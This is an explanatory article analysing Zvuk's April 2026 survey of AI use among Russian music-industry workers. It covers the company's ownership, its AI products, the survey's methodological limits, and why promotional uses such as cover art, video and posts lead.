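# The Zvuk survey of AI use in the music industry, April 2026

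## What is Zvuk, and what can AI do for a musician?

In April 2026 the Russian music service Zvuk surveyed 1,000 people in the music industry about artificial intelligence (AI). Of these, 85% had used AI and 61% used it regularly, mostly for cover art, video and social media posts.

Zvuk (Russian for "sound") is a music streaming service, similar to Spotify. It opened in 2010, early for a service of this kind in Russia. By 2020 it had more than 6 million registered users and 40 million songs, and it operated in Russia and other former Soviet countries, according to DLA Piper (2020), the law firm that advised Zvuk on its sale that year. The user figure includes accounts that are no longer used, so it probably overstates how many people used the service.

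### Who owns it

Sberbank (Sber), Russia's largest bank, bought all of Zvuk's shares in 2020 and renamed the service SberZvuk. The bank was then building a group of digital services that ranged from food delivery to telemedicine. According to ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank bought Zvuk audio streaming service* (2020), it planned to integrate Zvuk into that group as far as possible. Listeners could already sign in with their Sberbank ID, and the bank's payment service was to be added later. Mikhail Ilyichev, who had run Zvuk from 2014 to 2017, returned as chief executive.

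Sberbank formally owned Zvuk for twenty months. In May 2022, three months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, it transferred Zvuk, the video service Okko, its cloud computing business and a speech technology company to one buyer, a joint-stock company called Novye Vozmozhnosti ("New Opportunities"). Interfax's *Sberbank exits Okko, Zvuk, Cloud Technologies, STC* (2022), which drew on the state register of companies, lists the firm as Zvuk's sole owner from 17 May 2022. The firm had been founded only that March. It had a share capital of 10,000 rubles, the legal minimum and less than $200 at the time, and its controlling owner was Tatyana Portnykh, a former agent of a share registrar.

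Experts cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sber Sells Off Digital Services to Evade Sanctions* (2022) saw the sale as an attempt to shield the services from Western sanctions. US sanctions on a bank automatically extend to any company in which the bank holds a stake of 50% or more, so a subsidiary can benefit from being sold. Sberbank cited a change of strategy and a fair market price but did not disclose the terms. The Moscow Times also reported an assurance that the buyer was not affiliated with the Sber group. Still, a two-month-old firm with the minimum capital allowed by law is an odd buyer for a cloud provider and two national streaming services, and the sale may have changed little beyond the registered owner.

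Novye Vozmozhnosti is the last owner on record, so it probably still held Zvuk in April 2026, though the register entry is four years older than the survey. It seems safe to say that Sberbank was no longer the formal owner. In a September 2026 article about layoffs at Zvuk, *В бывшем стриминговом сервисе Сбербанка проходят увольнения. Под ударом технологический блок* (2026), the Russian technology news site CNews still described it as the bank's former streaming service.

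The same article is also good evidence that Zvuk and Sberbank never really separated. Two current employees and one former employee told CNews about the cuts, which fell mainly on technical staff. One of them had heard a figure of 150 to 250 people at a staff meeting, but Zvuk confirmed only that it was reviewing the structure of some teams. Managers told the people losing their jobs that the official reason was a failure to meet Sberbank's annual plans. These may have been the bank's own targets or targets it had set for Zvuk, but an independent company would be unlikely to explain its layoffs either way. Sberbank had also announced in 2022 that it would continue its partnership and joint marketing with the companies it was leaving. Zvuk in 2026 was therefore formally outside Sberbank but commercially close to it. This matters for the survey because Sberbank develops its own AI models, and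 Zvuk's AI products have relied on them.

### Its place in the market

Zvuk has a small audience compared with Russia's leading music services. *85% of Russian City Dwellers Use Music Streaming Services*, a 2025 survey by the Russian polling company ROMIR, covered residents of large cities. The 85% in its title is unrelated to Zvuk's 85%. Yandex Music, which belongs to the country's main search company, came first with 59% of users. VK Music, part of the social network VK, had 52% and was especially popular among people aged 18 to 24. MTS Music had 10%, while Zvuk and the music section of another social network, Odnoklassniki, each had 9%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because many people use more than one service.

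The market they share is growing quickly. *Музыкальный бизнес в России в 2026-м*, Kulikovsky's June 2026 review of the Russian music business, cites an estimate by Yandex Music, the market leader, that put Russian music streaming at 46 billion rubles in 2025, roughly half a billion dollars. That was 23% more than the year before, which implies about 37 billion rubles in 2024. Multiplying the 2025 figure by ROMIR's 9% would not give Zvuk's revenue, because ROMIR counted listeners in big cities, not the money they paid.

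Listeners still choose a streaming service partly for its catalogue, but ROMIR found that services were increasingly competing on products and technology. Automatic recommendations are the clearest example. About 87% of streaming users rely on them, and when ROMIR asked whose recommendations best suited their taste, 48% chose Yandex Music, 32% VK Music and only around 5% Zvuk. Zvuk is a small service that trails on recommendations, so it has a reason to try other features. This may partly explain how much AI it has presented publicly since 2023.

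### What Zvuk has done with AI

The first showpiece came in November 2023, a year and a half after the sale, when the Russian dance music duo Filatov & Karas released "Spoiler", a song and video made with several of Sber's models. According to www1.ru's *Spoiler*, SymFormer wrote musical parts, the image generator Kandinsky produced the video's visuals, and the virtual assistant Salyut sang backing vocals in the voice of Athena, one of its characters. GigaChat, Sber's large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), is also listed as a contributor. Its role isn't stated, but it may well have written lyrics.

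"Spoiler" was also an advertisement for STUDIO, the new Zvuk application the duo used, which was meant to let any artist and their team make songs and music videos with AI. Ilyichev, still chief executive, presented the song to musicians and listeners as a demonstration of what such products could do. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary musician could do with them, since Filatov & Karas were an established act with Zvuk's backing. www1.ru also mentions that Zvuk was already using neural networks to make playlist covers and images for social networks, a much more modest use that is closer to what the survey would find two and a half years later.

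In July 2026, three months after the survey, Zvuk launched "Singl", this time for listeners. A user describes the song they want in Russian or English, such as a touching greeting for their parents, and Singl produces the music, lyrics, title and cover picture. CNews' *«Звук» представил «Сингл»* (2026), which carried the company's announcement, quotes the new chief executive, Artem Lebedev, as saying that making music now takes no more effort than writing a message. Zvuk presented Singl as the first product of its kind on the Russian market. Subscribers to SberPrime, Sber's subscription package, get it free, another sign that the two companies remain close. The terms limit Singl to personal, non-commercial use, so a professional could not use it for a release even if the quality were good enough.

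The newest product, from 3 December 2026, is an AI assistant inside the Zvuk app, built on GigaChat. It does not make music. According to CNews' *В «Звуке» теперь можно обсуждать истории об артистах с помощью ИИ-ассистента* (2026), a listener can ask it about an artist's life or the difference between two genres, or have it find a half-remembered song ("a track from the 90s about rain") or put together a playlist. A button on each artist's page opens the conversation with ready-made prompts.

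Singl and the assistant did not exist when Zvuk surveyed the industry in April 2026, so they cannot have raised the figures. STUDIO and the playlist covers did exist. A company that has released or is developing such products has an obvious interest in hearing that musicians use AI.

### Three kinds of use

"Using AI" covers largely unrelated activities, such as asking a chatbot to shorten a concert announcement and releasing an album without playing or singing a note of it. Most uses that come up in surveys of musicians fall into three kinds.

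Promotional use means using AI to make the material that accompanies a song, such as its cover art, its video and the posts that announce it. For example, a singer releasing a single types a description of the cover she wants into an image generator, picks one of the results and uploads it with the track. AI doesn't change the recording itself.

An assistive tool is software that uses AI to help with one step of making music, such as mixing (balancing the parts against each other), mastering (the final adjustment of the finished recording) or removing noise. The notes and the performance still come from people. One example is stem separation, which splits a finished recording into parts such as voice, drums and bass. An ordinary audio file combines these parts into one signal, and for most of the history of recording nobody could separate them cleanly. Developers now train a neural network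 on songs for which they have both the finished mix and the original parts. The network estimates the vocal from the mix, for example, and training adjusts it to bring that estimate closer to the real vocal. After training on enough songs, it can separate recordings whose original parts are unavailable. A producer can then lift a vocal from an old record for a remix, and a guitarist can remove the guitar from a song and play along with the rest.

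A song generator produces all or part of a song from a written request. For example, a user can ask Suno for a sad country song about a lost dog and get a recording with melody, lyrics, accompaniment and a singing voice. In *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, an article for the recording magazine *Sound On Sound*, Inglis (2026) names Suno and Udio as typical song generators and distinguishes them from assistive tools, which help producers with work they already do. Singl is also a song generator.

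The three overlap somewhat. Singl delivers a cover picture along with the song, and "Spoiler" used AI for both the video and the musical parts. LANDR (2025), a company that sells online tools for musicians, found that the artists in its own survey who used song generators did so especially for single elements such as vocals and instruments. A songwriter who takes the backing vocals from Suno but writes and plays everything else herself has used a song generator under the definition here, even though her way of working seems closer to using an assistive tool.

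The distinction still matters because the three kinds differ greatly in how common they are. In *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), a survey by the music software company Moises and the research firm Water & Music, 71% of the sample used stem separation and 24% generated full songs. Moises is best known for its stem separation app, so its sample may well overrepresent people who use that feature, but a gap of nearly three to one is wide. A report that most musicians "use AI" therefore probably doesn't mean that most of them generate full songs.

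### Ever use and regular use

In the Zvuk survey, 85% of respondents had used AI at least once, and 61% used it regularly, meaning repeatedly as part of their work, as the respondent or the questionnaire defines it. The difference of 24 percentage points consists of people who have used AI but do not use it regularly. Some of them use it occasionally, while others may have tried an image generator once, disliked the result and never gone back. The 85% includes both groups. Within a fixed group of people, the share who have ever used AI also cannot fall, even if many of them stop using it, so regular use is the better guide to whether AI has become part of the job. However, respondents may interpret "regularly" differently, with one taking it to mean every day and another once per release.

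Another Russian survey shows how much the reported rate of AI use can depend on what counts as use. *Использование ИИ в креативных индустриях*, produced by the telecoms group MTS's AI company, MTS AI, with the Agency for Creative Industries, covered 568 people across the creative industries, including some of MTS AI's own clients. It found that 43% used neural networks regularly and 30.6% rarely. A news report could therefore say that fewer than half of creative workers use AI regularly, or that almost three quarters use it at all.

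MTS AI reported in its summary that only 8.1% do not use neural networks. That figure leaves out another 17.8% who were still planning to start, so about 26% were non-users. The 73.6% who used AI regularly or rarely are also not quite comparable to Zvuk's 85%, which counts anyone who has ever used it. MTS AI sorted people by what they were doing at the time, so someone who had tried AI and dropped it would probably have been counted as a non-user.

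## What did Zvuk find, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Zvuk's survey of 1,000 people found that 85% had used AI, that 61% used it regularly, and that people used it mostly for promotion. Little else is known about the survey. The missing details include its exact dates, how Zvuk found the respondents, how it worded the questions, whether singers answered differently from, say, label managers, and any comment Zvuk made on the results.

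The share of respondents who named each use is also not given, so it is hard to tell how far ahead promotional use was. "Mostly" could describe a survey in which 60% made covers with AI and 10% used it for mixing, or one in which the figures were 35% and 30%. It could also refer to how often people use AI for each task. A label employee who writes posts with a chatbot every day and cleans up one recording a month uses AI mostly for posts, even though she would tick both boxes on a questionnaire.

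### What the two percentages imply

Of the 1,000 respondents, 150 had never used AI, 240 had used it but were not regular users, and 610 used it regularly. About 72% of the 850 who had tried AI were therefore regular users at the time of the survey.

The figure does not quite measure how many people stay with AI after trying it. The 240 may include someone who first opened an image generator that March and became a regular user by the summer, as well as someone who used AI every week for a year and then gave it up.

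The calculation also assumes that both percentages refer to all 1,000 people. Surveys often ask a follow-up question only of people who said yes to the first, and that detail can easily be left out of a short summary. If 61% was the share of the 850 who had tried AI, there were only about 519 regular users, or 52% of the sample, and about 331 people who had used AI but not regularly. The plainer reading is that Zvuk meant 61% of everyone it asked, but the base of the figure is not known.

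### Who belongs to the industry

"Members of the music industry" is a wider group than musicians. For example, the seven experts in Kulikovsky's review of the Russian music business are three people who founded or run record labels, the director of the streaming service KION Music, the operating director of a company called Pulse, the head of a venture club and the founder of a law firm. The review presents none of them as a musician, which is unsurprising in a business article, but all seven could truthfully have filled in a questionnaire for members of the industry.

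Other surveys openly mix occupations. *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync*, from the American music college Berklee and the software company Adobe, is based on 1,003 people, almost exactly as many as Zvuk asked. They were video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors (who choose music for films, series and advertisements). A percentage for the whole group could be quite different from the percentage for musicians alone.

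The same could be true of Zvuk's 61%. Suppose half of its respondents were musicians and the other half were managers, label staff and marketers. If 47% of the musicians and 75% of the others used AI regularly, the overall figure would be 61%, and a headline such as "61% of musicians use AI regularly" would be 14 points too high. The headline figure would be too low if the musicians used AI more than the others did, and about right if nearly all the respondents were musicians.

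A mixed sample seems more likely to raise the figure than lower it, because people who promote music routinely need cover art, video and posts. A singer who releases four singles a year needs four covers, while a marketing manager at a label may need one every week. The mix of jobs could also affect which uses rank highest. The audio software company Sonarworks commissioned the magazine *Sound On Sound* to survey about 1,200 musicians and engineers. According to Owsinski's *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech*, 64% of them were producers and recording engineers, who would presumably think of audio work before social media posts.

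### The margin of error

A thousand people may seem few for a whole industry, but the size of the sample is probably the least of its problems. If Zvuk had drawn its respondents at random, the likely error would be easy to calculate:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

p is the share the survey found, and n is the number of respondents. The square root gives the typical distance between a random sample's share and the true share, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin on each side of p for a 95% confidence range. If Zvuk drew many random samples and worked out a range from each, about 95 in 100 of them would contain the true share.

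For regular use, p is 0.61 and n is 1,000. The square root is about 0.015 and the margin is about 3 percentage points, which gives a range of 58% to 64%. For the share who have ever used AI, the margin is slightly over 2 points, which gives a range of about 83% to 87%. The size of the industry hardly affects the margin as long as it is much larger than the sample, but smaller subgroups have wider margins. If 200 of the respondents were managers and 61% of them used AI regularly, the margin for managers alone would be almost 7 points.

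However, the formula only works for a random sample, in which everyone in the industry had the same chance of being asked. Zvuk would have needed a nearly complete list of people in the industry to draw such a sample, and it is hard to see where it could have got that list. A rights society (a body that collects royalties for songwriters, composers and publishers) knows its own members but has no reason to list tour managers or album cover designers. It would have been much easier for Zvuk to write to artists and labels it already worked with, or to post a link and wait for responses.

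Either method would produce a non-probability sample, one not drawn at random, and nobody can calculate the error of such a sample from its size alone. The 3-point margin of error would then leave out the error from how Zvuk found people, which could easily be larger. Zvuk may have used a random sample, since its method is not known, but that would be unusual for a company survey of this kind.

Whom a survey invites can greatly affect its results. For example, about 80% of the Moises survey's 1,525 respondents came through Moises itself, according to ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026). Moises and Water & Music are careful about this in places, describing their figure for stem separation as the rate "in our sample".

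ArtistDirect also points out that surveys of music technology companies' users tend to find much more AI use than surveys of rights societies' members. Some of that gap is probably due to timing, because at least one of the rights society surveys asked about 2024 and the company surveys are more recent. But much of it must come from how respondents were recruited. Zvuk's figures would have the same weakness as those of Moises if it found its respondents through STUDIO, its own app for making songs and videos with AI, but would be considerably more reliable if it wrote to every label in its catalogue.

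### Who chooses to answer

Even a perfect list of people to invite would not guarantee a representative sample, because most people ignore surveys and those who care about the subject are more likely to answer. This bias is called self-selection. Somebody who makes covers with an image generator every week may be more willing to answer questions about AI than somebody who has never used it.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that Zvuk invited 10,000 people, 44% of whom used AI regularly, and that 14% of the regular users replied compared with 7% of the others. Zvuk would receive 616 answers from regular users and 392 from other people, so regular users would make up 61% of respondents. That result would be 17 points too high even if every respondent told the truth and Zvuk counted correctly.

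A larger survey would not correct any bias in who replies. If Zvuk sent 100,000 invitations and people responded in the same pattern, it would get about 10,000 replies and a margin of error below 1 point, but the share would still come out at 61%.

The same calculation works in reverse for other rates of answering. It is easiest with odds, the number of users for every non-user. Self-selection multiplies the true odds by how many times likelier users are than non-users to answer, so dividing the survey's odds by that number gives the true odds. The table applies this to both of Zvuk's figures, with "users" meaning regular users in the middle column and everyone who has ever used AI in the last one.

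| How likely users are to answer, compared with everyone else | True regular use behind a result of 61% | True ever use behind a result of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 76% | 92% |
| Equally likely | 61% | 85% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 51% | 79% |
| Twice as likely | 44% | 74% |
| Three times as likely | 34% | 65% |

As far as self-selection is concerned, the claim that most people in the industry have tried AI is much safer than the claim that most use it regularly. Regular users would only need to be about 1.6 times as likely to answer as everyone else for their true share to be below half, which seems quite possible in a survey about AI. People who had ever used AI would need to be almost six times as likely to answer as those who hadn't, which would make the survey very lopsided.

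It is not known how likely AI users were to answer Zvuk's survey, or whether Zvuk offered a prize for answering. A badly chosen prize can make a sample less representative. A free year of an AI music app, for example, would appeal mainly to people who already like such apps. Cash or concert tickets would be more neutral.

The bias can also go the other way, as the first row of the table allows. Musicians who hate AI also care about the subject, and some would welcome a chance to complain. The people most likely to be missing are probably those who don't care either way. MTS AI's survey of Russia's creative industries offers a small hint of this. When MTS AI asked why people did not use neural networks, 53% cited doubts about the quality of the results and only 9% a lack of interest. People with no interest in neural networks are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about them, so the 9% may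 well be too low for the same reason that Zvuk's 61% may be too high. It is also possible that few creative workers are indifferent to AI.

### What counts as regular use

Because the word "regularly" is vague, survey results can differ widely. Owsinski reports that in the Sonarworks survey, only about 21% of respondents called themselves regular users, while almost 49% said they were still experimenting. The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to the Ozempic of the music industry* gives the same result in rounder numbers, with seven in ten using AI at least occasionally and one in five regularly. So only about 30% of the AI users in that survey were regular users, compared with about 72% in Zvuk's.

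Part of this difference may be real. The Sonarworks respondents mostly worked on recordings, while Zvuk's main uses lay outside the recording, and an image generator is probably easier to use regularly than a virtual singer. But the difference may also depend on whether respondents could answer "still experimenting". A guitarist might use AI to make the covers for the four singles he releases each year. If he can only choose between "regularly", "I have tried it" and "never", he will probably choose "regularly", because he does it for every single, and he would count towards a figure like Zvuk's 61%. If he can also choose "still experimenting", he may prefer that because it sounds modest and commits him to nothing, and he would then not be counted. Zvuk's answer options are not known.

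The wording of a question can also affect how many people report ever having used AI. To answer a single question such as "Have you used AI in your work?", respondents have to remember every occasion and know that it involved AI. A producer may not think of the noise removal in her editing program as AI unless the question lists it as an example.

LANDR's survey, which found that 87% of artists used AI in their work, covered 52 ways AI could help with creation or promotion. If just 4% of people used AI in each of those ways, and the uses were unrelated, 88% would use it in at least one. In practice, someone who makes covers with AI is more likely to make videos with it too, so the effect is smaller. Still, asking people about a long list of uses will find more users than asking the same people a single question. If Zvuk asked about covers, videos, posts, lyrics, mixing and so on separately,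 and counted everyone who ticked at least one box, its 85% figure is less striking than it looks.

### Use that people do not admit

Zvuk's figures could also be too low, because some people who use AI don't like to say so. The title of The Decoder's article makes a comparison with Ozempic, a weight-loss drug that many people are thought to take without mentioning it. Successful songwriters and producers reportedly also use song generators without mentioning it. Young Guru, who has worked with Jay-Z for many years as a sound engineer, thinks that most hip-hop built on samples now gets them from AI. Producers generate something that sounds like an old soul record and so avoid paying for a real one. This is one man's guess, though he is better placed than most people to make it.

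Some firmer evidence comes from *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026), which described research that classed nearly 40% of new releases as made wholly or partly with AI. The people who submitted the tracks had labelled about a third of these as human-made. Some of them may not have been hiding anything, since a singer who wrote and performed a song but used AI on one small part of it might honestly call it human-made.

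Pirate's *Over half of musicians will conceal AI use*, an older survey of more than 1,000 artists, does not fully support its title. It found that 48% would tell listeners if they had used AI to create a song. Not all of the other 52% said they would conceal it, and some may have been unsure. Only 25% of the artists had experimented with AI in music production by then, so the question was hypothetical for most of them. ArtistDirect seems to have mixed up these two numbers, since it gives 48% as the share who had used AI, although it may have meant a different Pirate survey. Zvuk's percentages could also be misreported if people repeat them without the questions behind them.

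Artists also find it easier to disclose AI use in a survey than to their fans, especially if the answers are anonymous. It is not known whether Zvuk's survey was anonymous. If it wasn't, an artist might hesitate to admit that a song generator made half of her latest release, since Zvuk also streams her music. She would have much less reason to hide an AI cover.

If some respondents hid their use of AI, this would probably distort Zvuk's ranking of uses more than its two percentages. An artist who admits to making covers with AI but not to generating vocals still counts toward the 85%, and toward the 61% if she makes covers often enough. She would be missing only from the figure for song generators. If 30% of respondents had used a song generator and a third of those hid it, the survey would show 20%. Cover art, video and posts could therefore lead partly because people don't mind admitting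 to them, though hidden use would have to be very common to explain the whole lead.

People can also exaggerate how much they use AI. A manager who wants to seem up to date may call himself a regular user after two conversations with a chatbot, perhaps more readily when the company running the survey has spent years promoting AI.

### Zvuk's own interest

Zvuk launched Singl three months after the survey. In the announcement, which CNews carried, the company described itself as changing from a listening service into a space where people can create their own tracks. A survey finding that 85% of the industry has used AI makes a product like Singl look normal and perhaps overdue.

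An interest like this can affect a survey even when all the answers are real. The company decides whom to invite, and its own customers are the easiest people to reach. It also writes the questions and chooses which figure to put in the headline. Zvuk's data would also support the headline that 39% of the industry does not use AI regularly, but a company that sells AI features is unlikely to choose that one.

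A company can also decide not to publish its survey. If ten companies survey musicians and only the five with the highest figures publish them, the published surveys will overstate AI use even if all ten were carried out properly. There is no evidence that Zvuk held back an earlier survey, and this risk applies equally to other company surveys in this field.

However, a sponsor's commercial interest does not make a result false, and companies do publish results that are awkward for them. Inglis mentions in *Sound On Sound*'s own article on the Sonarworks survey that Sonarworks also had an AI product to sell, a virtual vocalist called VoiceAI. Its survey still found that only about one in five respondents used AI regularly, which Owsinski called surprising and which can't have helped much with marketing. Moises and Water & Music reported that 58% of the AI users in their survey worried about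 authenticity and 55% about copyright and licensing.

With Singl about to appear, the most convenient finding for Zvuk would have been that professionals were already generating whole songs. Zvuk instead reported that they mostly used AI to make covers, videos and posts, which is a modest reason to believe the ranking. It is only modest because this finding was also fairly welcome to Zvuk, which already used AI for covers and social networks and, according to www1.ru, for promotional material aimed at artists' audiences.

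Another advantage of the Sonarworks survey was that a magazine ran it, which gave the sponsor fewer chances to shape the questions. It is not known whether Zvuk used an outside polling company or ran its survey itself.

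## Why is AI used mostly for cover art, video and social media posts?

To release a song, a musician needs a cover, several videos and a lot of text, and few musicians have learned to make these. AI can produce them quickly and at little or no cost. This is probably the main reason promotional use came first in the Zvuk survey, although the respondents' reasons are unknown.

### What a single needs

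Anya, an invented singer, has just received the finished recording of her new single from her sound engineer. Like most independent artists, she releases music through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services and passes on the royalties. Along with the audio, the distributor wants a cover, a square picture usually about 3,000 pixels on each side. Distributors commonly reject covers that are blurred, include web addresses or other companies' logos, or have text that doesn't match the artist and title on the form.

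Some services also show a short looping clip while a song plays. Spotify, which left Russia in 2022, requires clips of three to eight seconds, and Yandex Music has a similar feature. Anya needs vertical videos that fill a phone screen for social networks, and posts to announce the song, remind people of it and thank them for listening. She also needs a press text, which is a few paragraphs about herself and the song for journalists and playlist editors.

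A modest campaign for one recording might consist of one cover, one loop, ten vertical videos, fifteen posts and one press text, which is 28 items in total. Anya will need another 28 for her next recording.

### How AI makes the cover, the clips and the posts

An image model makes a cover out of random noise, which looks like the static on an old television. Developers add noise to a huge number of captioned pictures and train a neural network to estimate the added noise, much as they train one to estimate a vocal for stem separation. The trained network can then start from pure noise, estimate the noise in it, remove a little and repeat. A few dozen rounds produce a new picture.

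The written request, or prompt, steers every round. Another network turns Anya's words ("a girl at a night bus stop, blue light") into numbers, which the image model uses alongside the noisy picture. Many models make two estimates in each round, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

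If s is 1, the result is the estimate with the prompt. A higher value, such as 7, brings the picture closer to the prompt but reduces variety and can make the colours garish. Each run starts from different noise, so Anya can run the same prompt four times and choose among four covers.

A video model works in much the same way, but on many frames at once. Anya can supply her cover as the first frame and ask for falling rain and a slow camera movement. The model then removes noise from all the other frames together, which helps keep the position of the girl's hair consistent from one frame to the next. If the tool also lets her set the last frame, she can use the cover there too, so that the video loops without a visible jump.

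Longer videos take more work. In *AI Visualization as a New Trend*, an article about music videos for independent artists, Budnik, Guryanov and Evpak (2024) of Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE) report that AI tools at the time produced scenes of 4 to 16 seconds, which a person then cut together by hand. One of their examples is the 2024 video for "The Hardest Part" by the American musician Washed Out. The video's director, Paul Trillo, had no budget and spent six weeks assembling 55 scenes from OpenAI's video model Sora.

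Posts are the easiest part. A large language model writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the request and what it has written so far. Release announcements are fairly similar, so a likely continuation is usually good enough. Anya can paste in her lyrics and the release date and ask for fifteen posts in different tones. The press text needs more care because a model may add a plausible festival appearance that never happened.

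### Which tools Russian musicians can use, and where they fail

Russian musicians have domestic tools for cover art, video and social media posts. Sber offers Kandinsky for pictures and video and GigaChat for text, while Yandex has the image generator Shedevrum and the assistant Alice. Anya couldn't use one of Singl's covers on a release because Singl's terms don't allow commercial use. Foreign services such as Midjourney and ChatGPT are harder to access and pay for from Russia. Anyone with a suitable computer can also download and run an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

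Image models were bad at lettering for years. They learned what letters look like in pictures without learning to spell, so a title could come out with an extra letter or a meaningless squiggle. Newer models usually get short titles right, though they may still make more mistakes in Cyrillic than in Latin script because their training pictures contain less Cyrillic. A distributor can reject a cover with a misspelled title. Musicians can avoid this by generating the picture without text and adding the title in an ordinary image editor.

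A consistent face is harder to get because every new picture starts from new noise. The girl at the bus stop may have a similar but different face in the next clip. Newer tools reduce the problem by letting the user attach a reference picture. The HSE researchers, who worked with Kandinsky in 2023 and 2024, kept a red-haired, curly witch recognisable across several videos, but a wandering guitarist changed even within a single video.

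The researchers concluded that Kandinsky had learned to draw the witch, but that seems unlikely because prompts don't normally retrain a model. A witch with curly red hair may be a stock type that image models produce easily. Viewers of another AI video, made with a different model for a song by the Russian punk band Korol i Shut, joked about its tendency to show redheads.

Many of the other failures were stranger, such as women with beards, men in skirts and hands with the wrong number of fingers. Kandinsky could not show a cat accurately catching a fly. According to Budnik and colleagues, the models did worst with stories that depend on exact actions or everyday details, and best with those open to free interpretation. These models are now more than two years old and current ones are much better, but the older models' faults help explain why musicians first used AI for visuals that need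 very little precision, such as a dreamy cover for a sad song.

AI-generated images and video also carry a legal risk, however good they look. Kandinsky and the video tool Genmo allowed users to request a resemblance to a famous person, but Russia's Civil Code generally requires a person's consent before anyone uses their image. If Anya asks for a cover with a girl who looks like a well-known actress, the model may generate it, but Anya could face a legal claim for using it.

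### How audiences received AI visuals for three artists

The HSE researchers also tested how people reacted to such videos. They worked with three acts on Media Sharks, a record label at their university: the singer Jennie Moz-Art, the indie rock duo W&V, and Yoshshka, a partly virtual singer they invented for the study. The team made the videos mainly with Kandinsky, put them on YouTube without targeted advertising and sent out questionnaires.

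The first questionnaire was about Yoshshka's "Virtual Me". Of the 42 people who answered, 53% liked the video, 28% didn't and 20% were indifferent. About half watched to the end, and around 10% stopped after a few seconds. This is a mildly good result for an unknown singer, but the respondents were mostly in creative jobs and came from Jennie Moz-Art's contacts. AI also helped make the music, so some respondents may have been judging the song more than the pictures.

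Two later questionnaires compared W&V videos. "Oversize Sweater" used moving scenes, while "The Witch and the Vampires" consisted mainly of still pictures. Fewer than 15% of respondents disliked the visual oddities typical of AI in "Oversize Sweater", compared with about 45% for "The Witch and the Vampires". The researchers thought the first video was softer and more lyrical, so style may explain the difference as much as technique does.

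When asked whether animation or still pictures were more expressive, 36.4% of respondents chose animation, 18.2% chose still pictures, 27.3% found both interesting and 18.2% found neither interesting. Budnik and colleagues took this as proof that animation would gradually replace stills. But the percentages match 4, 2, 3 and 2 people out of 11, so as few as four people may have chosen animation. A larger group could also give these percentages if its size were a multiple of 11.

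The view counts are also hard to interpret. The AI video for Jennie Moz-Art's "Melody of Your Soul" averaged 508 views a month, compared with 268 for the original video. But the original had been out for two years, and videos tend to get many of their views soon after release. For "The Witch and the Vampires", a plain recording of the duo rehearsing got 624 views and the AI video 240, even though the rehearsal came out two weeks later. The questionnaire also brought viewers to the AI video, which got 145 of its 244 views by May 2024 in the six days when the researchers were collecting answers.

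The researchers estimated that the AI videos had earned 438 rubles in all, or less than $5. They then added 2,160.50 rubles for 149 views of a playlist of failed scenes. That is 14.50 rubles per view, but their other calculations use about 14.5 kopecks, so they appear to have mistaken kopecks for rubles. At the lower rate, the playlist would have earned about 22 rubles.

The experiments therefore show that a friendly audience will tolerate AI visuals and that some viewers will enjoy them, but not that the visuals attract many new listeners or earn much money. For a musician with a small following, AI video makes sense only if it is very cheap to make.

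### Testing the reasons

Musicians use AI more for promotion than for music because they can often make the music themselves but need someone else to make the cover art or video. Low cost alone doesn't explain the difference, since AI mastering and song generators are cheap too. Anya can write and sing her song without paying anyone, but if she can't draw, she would otherwise have to pay for a cover or ask a friend. If a designer charged 5,000 rubles, she would need about 35,000 YouTube plays at 14.5 kopecks each to earn it back.

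Moises and Water & Music found that 78% of professionals in their sample used AI, compared with 60% of hobbyists. Professionals were also twice as likely to pay $50 or more a month for AI tools. This is evidence against the low-cost explanation, which suggests that the musicians with the least money would use AI the most. Professionals release more music and have more deadlines, so the amount of work may matter more than the price of each item.

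Lack of design skill is a better explanation. A singer who has spent years learning to hear whether a vocal works may know almost nothing about typefaces or video editing, so AI helps her most with those. She may also be easier to satisfy with visuals, since she might miss a flaw in a picture's lighting but would notice a slightly wrong vocal at once. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because many singers can't mix or master either. It would also apply less to a label that employs designers.

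Constant demand for video and posts is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In Berklee's 2026 survey, 75.3% of musicians had felt pressure in the past year to make videos alongside their music. Music Connection's *Berklee Study Reveals Video Has Become Essential to Music Careers* (2026) also reports that 75.9% of respondents believed artists who actively make video and social content have different career outcomes. Berklee goes further, claiming that video "directly shapes career outcomes", but the figure only measures what respondents believe. Even if outcomes do differ, successful artists may have more time and staff for making videos.

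The other Berklee results show that video and music are now closely linked. 92.2% of all respondents used their original music in video projects in some form, and 83.7% had at some point picked a trending sound first and built a video around it.

Musicians elsewhere report the same pressure. *Musicians at Work in the Platform and AI Era* (de Rijk and Prey, 2026) found that 69% of the musicians surveyed spent more time promoting their music online than they had a few years earlier. Nearly a quarter spent over half their working time on tasks such as social media, tour planning and talking to fans. The survey covered about 1,200 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Global musicians face the same streaming paradox, new study finds*. Russia was not included, but Russian musicians also have to produce posts for social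 networks.

However, 89% of the musicians in that survey did not use AI or automation when interacting with fans. A musician may let a chatbot draft an announcement but still want to answer fans' messages herself. Demand for more material probably explains AI posts and videos, but not every kind of promotion.

The Berklee survey also contains the best evidence against Zvuk's ranking. These are the shares of musicians who used AI for each purpose:

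| Use of AI | Share of musicians |
|---|---|
| Help with mastering or mixing | 32.8% |
| First ideas, melodies or reference tracks, later reworked | 32.5% |
| Stem separation, vocal isolation or cleanup | 31.4% |
| Lyrics | 30.9% |
| Full backing tracks in finished work | 26.2% |
| Visuals or cover art for releases | 25.4% |

Cover art ranks last of the six uses. Another 17.5% experimented with AI but did not use it in released work. The 32.5% for first ideas is a share of musicians, not of all 1,003 respondents. *La otra cara de la IA en la música* (Menghini, 2026) gives the figure without this base. Musicians made up 36.5% of the sample, and another 4.2% were equally musicians and video creators, so the table describes roughly 370 to 410 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be between 4 and 5 points, too large to rank the top four uses.

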